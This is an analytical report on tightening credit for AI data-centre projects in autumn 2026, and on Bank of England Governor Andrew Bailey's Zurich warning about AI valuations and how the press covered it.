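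CoreWeave's bonds had fallen too far for that explanation. They yielded around 15%, and 杨 reports that the spread on its unsecured debt (debt not backed by particular assets) passed 1,000 basis points for the first time. At that spread, CoreWeave would pay $100 million a year more than the US government per $1 billion borrowed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in mid-October that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. That could have been true of loans secured on its chips and customer contracts, but buyers of its unsecured bonds were demanding much higher returns.

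Banks were also becoming cautious before the election. Mills reported on 16 October that they were pulling back to avoid having too much money in one sector, and that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, had confirmed his bank was tightening credit. Two weeks later, 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) described bankers struggling to pass AI risk on to insurers and other investors. The cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle had climbed to levels more typical of borrowers with poor credit ratings. Citadel Securities, a trading firm whose warning to clients prompted part of that article, did not forecast a credit crunch. Large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that week.

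### Oracle's notice and ING's loan sale

Project Jupiter, a large data centre under construction in New Mexico, gave lenders a specific reason to worry about delay. It is part of Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Oracle is the main tenant, and a unit of Blue Owl is the developer. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to excuse or postpone a contractual duty because of events outside its control. Oracle cited possible delays in securing power.

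Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) gives the best account of the terms, although it relies on one unnamed person. That person said Oracle was itself responsible for securing the power, could not end the lease under any circumstances and had to pay the project's debt costs. The notice would let Oracle pay a lower, construction-stage rent for longer. Blue Owl would still collect the full rent for as many years as planned, but starting later. It had about $3 billion of equity in the project, earning 9% a year during construction and an expected 11% afterwards. On those figures, each year of delay would reduce its income that year by about $60 million.

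Oracle said the project remained on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments. But by mid-October, about $18 billion of loans for the site were trading at prices low enough to suggest that investors doubted they would be repaid in full. If Oracle must pay the debt costs in every case, those doubts were largely about Oracle's ability to pay or whether it would dispute the contract, rather than about the building.

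A $25 million piece of that debt, the Project Jupiter loan, came up for sale on 5 November, the day of the stock market fall. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that ING, a Dutch bank, was auctioning it in a package of 12 data-centre loans worth about $500 million. The package also included debt of the operators Vantage Data Centers and CyrusOne. Buyers had until 19 November to bid, with a minimum of $10 million.

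The auction may be a sign of growing pessimism after the election, as 樊 presents it, but it is weak evidence because banks often sell loans to free up capital or reduce their exposure to one industry. Ehsan (2026) points out in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that nobody had reported a discount on these loans or said that any of the borrowers were in trouble. ING had not confirmed the sale, and Bloomberg had identified it through unnamed people.

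The auction was unusual because banks normally sell such loans quietly, one at a time. Preparing a dozen for sale usually takes more than a day, so ING had probably decided to sell before share prices fell on 5 November, though not necessarily before the vote. By 18 November the French bank Société Générale was also looking for buyers, and the two banks hoped to sell up to $800 million between them, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026).

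### What Reuters reported on 9 November

Four days after the fall, Reuters reported that lenders had become cautious even about deals they had previously considered safe. Some banks that had been "lining up" to fund AI projects a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to take on more, even when a leading technology company guaranteed the payments. The people who described this change spoke anonymously, while most of those who spoke on the record described longer-running pressures.

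| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Some banks are reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees | Several unnamed banking and credit sources |
| The change came in just the past few days | Two unnamed sources |
| Backing from Anthropic or Google does not persuade some lenders | The same two sources, who named no lender |
| Lenders are testing cash flows and examining contracts more closely | Two unnamed sources |
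| Nebius dropped a planned high-yield bond in October | One unnamed source |
| Debt investors' books are full | Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray |
| Most banks and credit investors will wait and see | Jay Bala, chief executive of the $300 million investment firm AIP |
| Hyperscalers' spreads have widened more than those of other companies | Yuri Seliger, a credit analyst at Bank of America |

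Reuters also quoted Tan Teck Long, the head of the Singapore bank OCBC, as saying that his bank structured its deals to make sure there was cash flow. That describes careful lending but does not show that OCBC had become more careful that week.

Mills's report that banks were pulling back in mid-October seems to conflict with the claim that lenders changed their minds within days, but both can be true if caution spread from weaker borrowers to stronger ones. In October, the clearest difficulties were at CoreWeave and at projects connected with Oracle, while the largest technology companies could still borrow tens of billions in a week. A weaker borrower could then get a loan with a guarantee from one of those companies, but by 9 November some lenders apparently no longer accepted such guarantees. Different banks may also have become cautious at different times.

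According to the unnamed sources, lenders were now studying the contract clauses that set out the service a project's operator must provide, its deadlines for starting work, and the conditions under which a large customer could cut or cancel its commitment. These clauses determine how much a long lease is worth. A tenant with a 15-year lease may have the right to leave if the data centre opens nine months late. If a moratorium or a slow permit delayed the opening, the lender could then lose the tenant as well as a year of rent.

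A tenant's right to leave early would also expose the lender to large losses later in the lease. If the owners of a data centre borrow $800 million at 7% and repay it in equal yearly payments over 20 years, they still owe about $688 million after five years. If the tenant left then, the lender would depend on a replacement tenant to recover most of the loan.

Lenders were also testing whether projects could pay their debts in an economic downturn, which means recalculating the coverage ratio with lower income. A project with little income to spare might still get a loan, but a smaller one, so its owners would have to contribute more of their own money.

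Reuters' sources did not explain why backing from Google or Anthropic was no longer enough. A plausible reason is that banks limit how much they lend to any one company or on its guarantee. This is more likely than doubt about Google's ability to pay, given the size of its other businesses. A bank that has already lent to Google and to several projects with a Google guarantee may have reached its limit, however safe another loan looks.

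Anthropic's guarantee has a different weakness, because Anthropic's income comes almost entirely from AI. A slump that stopped a neocloud from paying its rent could also leave Anthropic short of money. Anthropic's finances were improving, and Mills reports that it generated more cash than it spent in the third quarter, but a lender deciding on a 15-year loan has to consider more than one good quarter. Google and Anthropic declined to comment.

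### How much more borrowers were paying

Spreads measure lenders' caution better than bond prices do because they exclude changes in government bond yields. Seliger told Reuters that the spread on ten-year hyperscaler debt had widened by about 50 basis points since the start of the year, compared with roughly 20 for high-quality industrial companies with no connection to AI.

An increase of 50 basis points adds $50 million a year to the interest on $10 billion of new debt, or $500 million over ten years. The industrial companies' increase of 20 basis points would add $20 million a year on the same amount. The difference of about $30 million a year therefore reflects something particular to the hyperscalers, such as how much they are borrowing or the risk of their AI spending.

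The increase is small for companies of this size. In the quarter to September, Amazon spent $50 million on property and equipment about every hour and a half. An extra half a percentage point would not make Amazon cancel a data centre it expected to be profitable. The spread also covers the whole year to early November, so it does not show how much lenders' attitudes changed after the election or the fall in the stock market.

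Weaker borrowers faced a much larger increase. Reuters reported that CoreWeave's bond prices had dropped sharply and that the pullback was greatest among neoclouds and independent data-centre operators. According to Ehsan, CoreWeave's interest bill had already reached $640 million in the second quarter. Replacing old loans at the new rates would raise it further.

JPMorgan's accounts show how quickly a bank's exposure can grow. At the end of September it had $29 billion of loans for "other income-producing properties", a category that includes data centres. These loans made up 12% of its commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier, and the category had risen from fourth largest to second largest, behind apartment buildings.

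The $29 billion category includes other kinds of property and excludes loans against chips and general loans to technology companies, so it is not JPMorgan's total lending for data centres. If $29 billion is 12% of the bank's commercial property book, the whole book is about $242 billion, and 8% of that would be about $19 billion. The category has therefore probably grown by about $10 billion, or more if the book has also grown. JPMorgan declined to comment.

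### Full loan books or lost confidence

A lender can refuse a new AI loan without changing its opinion of AI. Poggi described investors who had lent freely for a year and were now deciding whether they had lent all they would "this year". If so, some could start again in January, when they have new money to invest, or once they have sold some existing loans. Asian banks faced a similar constraint. 杨 reports that AirTrunk's plans included a loan of about 2 billion Singapore dollars, which Bloomberg regarded as an important test because local banks were close to their limits for the sector.

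Nebius's borrowing also shows that lenders were still willing to finance AI. The company considered a high-yield bond in September but decided against it in October, when it obtained its $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup. The loan, however, gave Citigroup a senior, secured claim, which buyers of an ordinary high-yield bond would usually lack.

Investors may have been willing to buy the bond, and Nebius may have chosen the loan because it was cheaper. The only source for the decision was one unnamed person, who gave no reason, and the company did not respond to Reuters.

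Other companies also borrowed, or expected to. According to Ehsan, Oracle priced $20 billion of shares and bonds on election day, despite the trouble over Project Jupiter. The Business Times' *Bain’s Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion* (2026) reported that an operator in Malaysia wanted to enlarge a loan that began at $2.8 billion. Two days later, The Star's *Singapore’s PDG seeks US$1.2bil loan for Malaysia data center* (2026) reported that Princeton Digital Group was seeking up to $1.2 billion for its Malaysian sites. Neither article shows that the company got the money, but borrowers and their bankers rarely ask for more when they expect nobody to lend.

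Full loan books do not fully explain why lenders became more selective, however. A bank that had reached its lending limit would have little reason to study a tenant's right to cancel, because it would turn down the loan whatever the contract said. Lenders who study these clauses are still considering the loan and are worried about being repaid.

Limits and doubts are also connected, because banks usually expect to pass many of their loans on to insurers and investment funds, which frees them to lend again. If those buyers lose confidence, loans build up at the banks until the banks reach their limits. A banker may then truthfully say that the bank still believes in AI but has no room for more loans, even though it ran out of room because other investors had doubts. In late October, 金融界 described the difficulty of moving AI risk off banks' books, which fits this explanation.

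### Tighter lending and the stock market fall

Tighter lending contributed to the decline in AI shares during October, but there is little evidence that it set off the much larger fall of 5 November. That fall made lenders more cautious.

Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, warned at a conference in Singapore on 13 October that financing could replace component shortages as the industry's main bottleneck. Technology shares fell that day, and Joshua Meyers, a JPMorgan analyst, called the warning the most direct cause, 杨 reports. This is one analyst's opinion, but it links a fall in share prices to worries about lending three weeks before the election.

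CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, made a similar connection that week in an internal memo, partly blaming a 17% fall in his company's shares on the failed listings and borrowing difficulties of Firmus, AirTrunk, Lambda and Nscale. He had an obvious interest in blaming others, and argued that CoreWeave had the revenue and scale those companies lacked. Still, the failures showed investors that a neocloud might struggle to raise its next round of funding, whatever they thought of CoreWeave's business.

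Falling share prices were also affecting fundraising. AirTrunk postponed its listing as Asian shares reached their lowest level in more than two months, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone-backed AirTrunk delays Singapore Reit IPO amid AI stock sell-off, sources say* (2026). So by mid-October, falling share prices and difficulty raising money were making each other worse, although the weak debt issuance and Oracle's notice in September came before the Nasdaq's peak.

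This time, shares of suppliers and neoclouds began to fall on 4 November, the day before the main fall and the news of ING's auction. The election result was also new information for investors. The auction news may have added to the main fall, but a $500 million loan sale is tiny beside a $2.5 trillion loss in market value. On 9 November, Reuters' sources said lenders' attitudes had changed within the past few days. Reuters also wrote that the drop in share prices had "exacerbated" the pullback, which implies that the pullback had already begun. The vote and the main fall were only two days apart, so the sources' timing is too imprecise to separate their effects on lenders.

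Higher interest rates could have hurt both shares and lending in October, but they are a poor explanation for the further tightening in November, because the ten-year government yield had fallen from 5.22% on 13 October to 4.84% on 5 November. Doubts about revenue are a more likely common cause of the selloff and the tighter lending. In mid-October the research company Gartner forecast that AI providers would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue, according to Mills. The comparison understates what the spending will earn, since a data centre that opens in 2029 will earn most of its income after 2030. But anyone who accepted it would have had reason both to sell AI shares and to refuse AI loans, regardless of what other investors were doing.

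Falling share prices can make lenders more cautious even when a company's data centres and customers haven't changed. Suppose a neocloud owes $30 billion and its shares are worth $20 billion, so investors value the whole business at $50 billion. The business could lose 40% of its value before it was worth less than its debt. If the share price halves, the business is worth $40 billion, and a further loss of only 25% would have the same effect. Its lenders then have less protection against losses and are likely to charge more or lend less.

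The lower share price also makes it harder for the neocloud to raise money without lenders. If it sells $2 billion of new shares when it is worth $20 billion, the buyers get about 9% of the company, compared with about 17% if it is worth $10 billion. Existing shareholders who expect that much dilution may sell first, which lowers the price again.

If the neocloud cannot borrow or sell shares, it has to delay construction and order fewer chips. Investors then expect Nvidia and AMD to sell less, and the chipmakers' shares fall too, especially those of a chipmaker that has guaranteed the neocloud's debts.

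## Bailey's Zurich speech of 9 November and his earlier warnings

Four days after the fall in US technology shares, Andrew Bailey said at the University of Zurich that investors might be overestimating how much AI would earn, or how soon. He did not say that a bubble had formed, and he credited AI investment with helping the UK economy. Bailey and the Bank of England had been giving similar warnings for 13 months.

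### A lecture planned before the selloff

Bailey spoke in a lecture series run by the Swiss Institute of International Studies (SIAF, from its German initials). SIAF had set the date by late July, when it announced only that the Governor would assess Europe's economic challenges. By 30 October, before the US elections, it had published a title and a short abstract. The abstract, in SIAF's *Central Bank Independence in Today's World*, calls independence "a critical institutional foundation" of economic policy and does not mention AI.

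Bailey had already given two speeches on central bank independence in 2026. In April, he told an audience at Columbia University that the concept was incomplete and therefore easier to challenge (*Central bank independence*, 2026). In September, he argued in *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026) that central banks protect stable money and a resilient financial system by keeping some decisions away from short-term political pressure.

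The Zurich lecture was therefore not scheduled in response to the selloff, although Bailey could have revised the text to address it between 5 and 9 November. According to *Speeches*, the Bank of England's online list, the Bank published the text at 17:25 GMT, five minutes before the lecture was due to start.

EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) gives the fullest account of the lecture. Bailey argued that fading memories of the financial crisis were adding to pressure to relax financial rules. He accepted that Britain's rules were imperfect, but said post-crisis reforms had helped the financial system withstand recent shocks. He also said that decisions about financial stability attract louder lobbying than decisions about interest rates. A central bank that warns about a profitable boom can expect some of that lobbying, which may be why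 Bailey discussed AI in a lecture on independence.

### Bailey's two roles

Bailey has been Governor of the Bank of England since March 2020. As Governor, he chairs the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. The FPC can act on those risks, for example by requiring banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

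He also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators and reports to the G20 group of large economies. The FSB can recommend rules but cannot impose them. The role gives him a reason to discuss risks that start outside Britain, including the share prices of US technology companies.

Those shares would concern any Governor of the Bank of England, because UK pension funds own them and London is a centre for trading and lending by firms from around the world. In October 2025, the FPC noted that Britain's open economy and its role in international finance left it exposed to global risks of this kind.

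The Bank published the Zurich lecture as a speech by its Governor. It was not an FPC decision, and the published accounts do not mention any new rule for banks or investors.

### How investors could be wrong about AI

According to Alencar, Bailey said that financial markets overvalue "uncertain future returns" and that this is essential to risk-taking. Investors who waited for proof that a new technology would be profitable would seldom finance one. On this view, high prices for AI companies are not foolish in themselves, but they expose shareholders to losses if the companies fall short of investors' hopes.

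Markets could overestimate AI's returns even if the technology works well, because a useful product may not be very profitable. If several developers sell similar models and compete on price, for example, much of the benefit goes to their customers. A law firm might save thousands of hours of work a year while the company that supplied its software barely covers its costs.

The returns could also be as large as investors hope but "take longer to be realised than predicted". Bailey compared AI with electricity in Thomas Edison's time. Economists call both general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries can use them. Such technologies tend to pay off slowly because their users have to change how they work. American factories took several decades to switch from steam to electric motors, and they gained most when they rearranged their buildings and machines around electric power.

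Bailey conceded that there were "good reasons to believe that the world moves faster now". A business can start using an AI model over the internet without rewiring a factory. But fast adoption does not guarantee that suppliers will profit quickly, and AI chips become outdated sooner than early power station equipment did. If customers arrive three years late, a data centre's owner may have to replace many chips before they have earned back their cost.

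Investors can also make the mistake of pricing competing companies as if all of them will succeed. Bailey gave the example of Netscape, whose browser dominated the market in the 1990s before Microsoft and others overtook it. People who expected the web to become important were right, but Netscape still lost its lead.

The error is easy to miss because each company's price can look reasonable on its own. Suppose three companies compete for a market that will make the winner worth $300 billion and the losers worth nothing. If they have equal chances, each is worth $100 billion today. If each trades at $200 billion, investors are pricing each as if it had a two-in-three chance of winning, and the three together cost $600 billion. Investors would lose half of that even if the forecast for the market were right.

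Bailey also thought that a loss of public trust in AI could lower asset values until companies and authorities dealt with the causes. Customers might use AI less, or governments might restrict it. Public opposition had just reduced share prices through the US local votes of 3 November, but those voters were deciding on buildings in their own towns rather than on AI models. Neither Alencar nor EconoTimes reports that Bailey linked the votes to his warning.

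Bailey treated an AI bubble as a possibility that a central bank should prepare for, but he did not declare that AI shares were in one. "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science," he said. The distinction is practical because a regulator can ask whether banks would survive a large fall in share prices without first deciding whether those prices are wrong.

### What a delay costs an investor

Late returns make an investment worth less today, even if all the expected money eventually arrives. Investors pay less for money they will receive later because they could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime, and because the money may never come. The discount rate is the yearly return they demand for the wait and the risk.

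At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $100 due in five years is worth $100 ÷ 1.10⁵, or about $62, today. If the same payment arrives in eight years, it is worth $100 ÷ 1.10⁸, or about $47. The three-year delay lowers the price by a quarter, although the payment is still $100.

| Discount rate | Value of $100 due in five years | Value of $100 due in eight years | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
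| 5% | $78 | $68 | 14% |
| 10% | $62 | $47 | 25% |
| 15% | $50 | $33 | 34% |

A delay reduces present value more at higher discount rates, which investors usually apply to riskier companies. Rising interest rates add to the loss. If the three-year delay coincides with an increase in the discount rate from 10% to 12%, the value of the $100 falls from $62 to about $40, or by 35%. US interest rates had been rising since late summer 2026, so investors in AI had reason to worry about both delays and higher rates.

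The Nasdaq Composite fell by about 12% between its record on 6 October and its close on 5 November. At a 10% discount rate, a delay of about one year and four months in all expected returns would justify a fall of that size. This only illustrates the scale. The companies in the index already earn large profits, many from businesses other than AI, so the delay to their AI income alone would have to be much longer.

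A fall in AI shares could mean that investors expect less from AI, or that they expect as much as before but later. The share price alone does not show which. At a 10% discount rate, a buyer would pay about $47 today for either $75 in five years or $100 in eight years.

A shareholder who can wait out a delay still makes money. Someone who pays $62 and receives $100 after eight years earns about 6.1% a year instead of the expected 10%. That is a poor reward for the risk, only about 1.3 percentage points more than ten-year US government bonds yielded on 5 November. An investor who has to sell when the delay becomes clear gets $47 and loses a quarter of the money.

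Borrowers are in a worse position because their debts grow while they wait. If a company borrows $62 at 10% and adds the interest to the loan, it owes about $100 after five years, which an expected return of $100 would cover. If the same return takes eight years to arrive, the company owes about $133 and the return no longer covers the debt. An AI project can therefore fail just because its income arrives later than forecast. Builders have paid for many data centres with loans, so a delay in AI profits could hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

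### AI's support for the UK economy

Bailey also said that investment in AI was helping the UK economy hold up better than expected, particularly in business services such as consulting and accountancy. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) points out that he gave no figure for the investment or its contribution to growth. His remark therefore reflects his view of the economy and does not show how much AI had added to it.

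He had made a similar point in mid-October. Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026) reported that he found the economy more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment. He also saw little evidence of second-round inflation, in which higher prices lead workers to seek higher wages and companies to raise prices again.

Spending on software, equipment and staff adds to economic activity immediately, whether or not it proves worthwhile. Any improvement in productivity comes later, once businesses have learned to produce more with the same work. Bailey's remark about the UK concerned the present, while his optimism about AI, digital technology and robotics was mainly about the future. He thought these technologies could raise the rate at which many economies can grow without overheating.

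He contrasted this prospect with the conflicts in Europe and the Middle East, which had raised prices and reduced activity at the same time. Central banks find such shocks hard to handle because higher interest rates slow inflation but weaken the economy further. Better productivity, by contrast, allows output to grow with less pressure on prices.

Bailey's optimism is compatible with his warning. AI could do a great deal for the economy while the shares of AI companies lose money, as the example of cheap software for law firms suggests. But because the UK gains from AI investment, a sudden loss of confidence would do more damage. If scarce finance led companies to cut their AI spending, economic activity would lose that support at once, perhaps before productivity had improved.

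Bailey also said that the most advanced models had increased the threat of cyberattacks, which central banks already faced. He called for more testing of models before and after release, and for better reporting, monitoring and investigation of incidents. He said testing might show that people need more ways to intervene in AI systems, and argued that reliable human control would help maintain public trust.

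### Warnings from October 2025 to October 2026

Bailey or the FPC warned about AI share prices at least nine times before the Zurich lecture. The first of these warnings was in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), which the Bank published six days after the meeting. The FPC judged that the risk of "a sharp market correction" had increased. The committee used "correction" to mean any large fall from excessive prices, without the 10% threshold that applies to a share index.

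Insurance Journal (2025) reported that technology companies focused on AI looked especially vulnerable if investors became less optimistic about AI's impact. Lenders showed no such caution at the time, and spreads had narrowed since June 2025. By November 2026, however, spreads on hyperscalers' debt had widened.

Lichtenberg's *Bank of England on AI mania* (2025) highlighted the FPC's comparison of particular measures of share valuations with their levels at the peak of the dotcom bubble, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000. *All chips in!* (2025), a Bank of England staff analysis from later that month, explains that some US share indices were trading at close to dotcom-era multiples, partly because AI companies made up a growing share of them.

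A valuation multiple is a company's share price divided by a measure such as its yearly earnings per share. If a share costs 40 times earnings and investors normally pay 20 times, earnings must double for the multiple to return to normal without the price falling. The Bank's analysts accepted that AI might transform the economy enough to justify such prices, but considered the outcome uncertain.

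Prices kept rising after these first warnings, and the Nasdaq Composite set its record on 6 October 2026, almost exactly a year later. An investor who had sold in response to the FPC's warning would have missed those gains. The FPC wanted banks and investors to prepare for a fall and had not said when one would come, so its warning was of little use for deciding when to sell.

Bailey had already made the central argument of the Zurich speech on 6 November 2025, just over a year before he gave it. He said there could be an AI bubble even though the technology would probably raise productivity a great deal, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025). He thought the uncertainty was about future returns, not really about AI's potential.

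In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank also warned that debt was playing a fast-growing role in the AI sector, which Bailey called a "particular hotspot", according to Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot-com bubble, Bank warns*. Closer links between AI companies and credit markets meant that trouble could spread to the wider economy. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* added that falling share prices can reduce people's savings, including their pension funds, and that the International Monetary Fund had also warned about a fall.

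Bailey returned to the subject in February 2026 at a conference in AlUla, Saudi Arabia. Bailey (2026), in *The world today*, began by saying the world economy had been "remarkably resilient". But he also warned of complacency in financial markets and said expectations of productivity gains from AI "could be disappointed", according to Yahoo Finance's *Beware AI bubble if productivity boom fails to deliver, warns Bailey* (2026).

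The conflict in the Middle East then gave the FPC a new reason for concern. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes how higher energy prices and weaker growth could expose several weaknesses at once, including high asset prices, government debt and private credit. Investors can often cover a loss in one market by selling assets in another, but this is much harder when prices are falling in both. According to the summary in Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes FPC record* (2026), the FPC considered valuations "particularly stretched" for US technology companies focused on AI.

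The phrase that Bailey repeated in Zurich dates from early June at the latest. "Everybody is currently priced to be a winner," he said, adding that in history "everybody normally isn't a winner". City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* also quotes him as saying that investors could "overvalue the whole thing". He had therefore made his arguments about competing companies and about returns in general five months before the selloff.

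In July, the FPC also warned that leverage (here, borrowing to buy shares) had increased significantly in equity markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $60 of savings and a $40 loan. If the shares fall by 25%, the investor loses $25 of the $60, or 42%, and the lender may demand more cash. Investors who have to sell shares to meet such demands push prices down further. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reported that the Bank also called AI valuations "more stretched" than before but still considered UK lenders resilient.

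Bailey's strongest words about debt came in late August, in a two-page letter he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the FSB. He warned that the debt used to fund AI could "amplify a future market correction", according to Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns AI bubble could trigger global market crash*. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)* describes how investors who lost money on AI shares could be forced to change their holdings in bonds and other markets. If they sold bonds to raise cash, bond prices would fall and companies with no connection to AI might have to pay more to borrow.

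Some summaries overstated the letter's certainty. The OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to the risk of a downturn "if the AI investment bubble bursts". This implies that a bubble exists, whereas Bailey's quoted phrase refers only to a possible fall in prices.

The warnings in September were largely about the technology itself. Hunt and Koopman (2026), in *Andrew Bailey*, reported on 15 September that Bailey called the latest advances an "OMG moment" because of the threat of financial crime. Two weeks later the FPC said that AI was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that Bailey called for an AI kill switch. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing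 as risks to economy rise*, reported that he wanted governments to test the most advanced models more thoroughly before their public launch.

The same round of warnings covered both share prices and debt. On 1 October, Dina quoted Bailey's remark that "not everybody always wins" alongside the Bank's estimate of about $450 billion in AI-related debt issuance. The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reported that the AI boom could cause wider market shocks if company earnings or productivity gains fell short. Technology shares peaked five days later.

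On 8 October, two days after the peak, Bailey told a conference in Istanbul that financial markets needed to be better prepared for future shocks, as *BoE-Chef Bailey fordert stärkere Finanzmärkte, um künftige Schocks abzufedern* (2026) reported. A week later, he commented on the resilience of the UK economy.

### What was new in Zurich

Much of what Bailey said about AI in Zurich repeated these earlier remarks. The two arguments most likely to be new concern the timing of returns and the effect of public trust on share prices.

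| Argument in the Zurich speech | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| AI's returns may be lower than investors expect | Bailey, November 2025 and February 2026 |
| Competing companies cannot all succeed | Bailey, by early June 2026 |
| AI models need more testing | Bailey, 30 September 2026 |
| AI investment is helping the UK economy | Bailey, mid-October 2026 |
| Returns may be good but late | Apparently new |
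| A loss of public trust could lower asset values | Apparently new |

Bailey may have raised the question of timing in June, when he said that investors could get AI valuations "wrong in a number of ways", since a delay is an obvious one. According to *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026), he insisted on 30 September that society must keep control of AI. In Zurich, he built on this by connecting control with share prices, arguing that people would lose confidence in AI if they could not reliably intervene in it.

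Neither Alencar nor EconoTimes reports any comment by Bailey on the selloff, the US elections or banks' growing reluctance to lend. Alencar mentions the trillions of dollars lost in the previous week, but as background to the speech. Bailey probably did not discuss the fall, because reporters would likely have led with a Governor's comment on the worst day for US shares since April 2025. Central bankers also tend to avoid commenting on daily market movements, since traders may act on what they say.

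It is more surprising that the reported passages on AI do not mention lenders. Bailey had written to the G20 about AI debt only ten weeks earlier, and Reuters published its report on cautious banks on the day he spoke. The passages deal with the value of investments and public trust, and do not repeat his August warning that debt could make a fall in the market worse.

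## How the selloff affected the reception of the speech

At least three of five reports from 9 and 10 November described Bailey's speech without mentioning the selloff. The clear exception was City AM, a London business newspaper, which reported his warning alongside the trillions of dollars in value that companies had lost over the previous week. EconoTimes published two reports and mentioned the fall in neither. Sebastian's *BoE's Bailey: AI investment already helping UK economy* (2026), in the fund-management magazine Investment Week, opened with the benefits to the UK economy.

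### Five reports of one speech

The Chinese site Sina Finance reported the speech first, in a one-sentence news flash at 17:28 GMT, three minutes after the Bank of England released the text and just before the lecture was due to begin. The table compares how this flash and the four longer reports presented the speech. Times are in GMT.

| Report | Headline | Opening claim | Fall in shares | Lenders' caution | Benefit to the UK |
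|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sina Finance, 9 Nov, 17:28 | None | AI returns may be strong, but markets may overvalue them or wait longer than expected | No | No | No |
| Alencar, City AM, 9 Nov, 18:19 | "Bailey warns AI may not 'live up' to market hype" | AI may not deliver returns fast enough, risking a sharp fall in valuations | Yes, in the second paragraph | Not in its account of the speech | Not in its account of the speech |
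| EconoTimes, 9 Nov, 20:20 | "Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity, Flags Valuation Risks" | AI investment helps explain the UK's resilience, but gains may come late or never | No | No | Yes, in the first sentence |
| EconoTimes, 9 Nov, 20:48 | "BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability" | AI investment threatens stability if returns disappoint or public trust weakens | No | No | Yes, in the second paragraph |
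| Investment Week, 10 Nov, 11:55 | "BoE's Bailey: AI investment already helping UK economy" | AI is already starting to benefit the UK economy | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | Yes, in the first sentence |

The two EconoTimes reports appeared 28 minutes apart but had nearly opposite emphases. Miriam Hart began with AI's benefits to the economy, and Celia Rowan began with its risks. Bailey's speech covered both, and the market had hardly changed between the two reports. Since one outlet's coverage varied this much in half an hour, the contrast between City AM and Investment Week could have arisen without the selloff.

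EconoTimes also covered the selloff. Its related articles include one by Rowan, published at 18:39, about how technology shares had moved since the midterm elections. Amazon was up 7% by Monday, while the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk and the AI cloud provider CoreWeave were down. Two hours later, Rowan reported Bailey's warning about AI valuations without mentioning these moves. She or her editors seem to have treated the speech and the selloff as separate stories.

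Investment Week seems to have made a similar choice. Its topic labels include productivity growth, public trust, supply shocks, central bank independence and markets in general, but not valuations, a bubble or the selloff. Its readers advise on and manage investments, so they would have known that share prices had fallen.

In their coverage of the speech, none of the five reports connected Bailey's warning with the banks that were becoming reluctant to finance AI. The reported parts of the Zurich speech gave journalists no reason to make the connection.

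### What Bailey said and what City AM added

City AM's headline slightly changed the meaning of Bailey's remark. Bailey said that "the timing may not live up to market expectations", in a sentence that Alencar quotes further down the article. The headline leaves out the timing, so the doubt seems to be about AI itself. The article's first sentence partly corrects this by adding that returns may not come fast enough. The headline also uses "hype" where Bailey said "expectations", though the version that appears with shared links uses his word.

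City AM wrote that the lecture "focused on the threat of AI to financial stability". Bailey's title was about central bank independence, and EconoTimes reported passages on financial regulation, lobbying, war and inflation. The organisers had announced the topic before the election, and their summary did not mention AI. A City AM reader could still easily conclude that Bailey had chosen AI as his subject because of the previous week's losses.

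The market news in the article came from Alencar, not Bailey. The article attributes the selloff to President Trump's election defeat and gives the size of Thursday's loss and Monday's partial recovery. It also mentions "suggestions that the AI bubble is bursting" without saying who made them. Because this passage comes straight after Bailey's point about Netscape, the selloff looks like an example of what he was warning about.

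The selloff and Bailey's warning are only loosely related. The election result, the most likely trigger for the selloff, threatened to slow the construction of data centres, which would delay AI's returns. Bailey was describing a different delay, the time a new technology takes to become profitable. Even if a data centre gets its permits on schedule, it can take years to attract enough paying customers.

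EconoTimes was more careful about the word "bubble". Both of its reports pointed out that Bailey had not said one existed.

### Coverage before the fall

If the selloff changed how journalists treated Bailey's warnings, earlier reports should differ. The closest match for the City AM article is Alencar's 31 August report for the same paper on Bailey's letter to the G20. Its headline said that markets were not ready for AI's rise or fall, and its summary listed heavy government borrowing, problems in private credit and "stretched" AI prices as risks. Alencar was therefore already leading with markets about nine weeks before the selloff, while technology shares were still rising towards a record.

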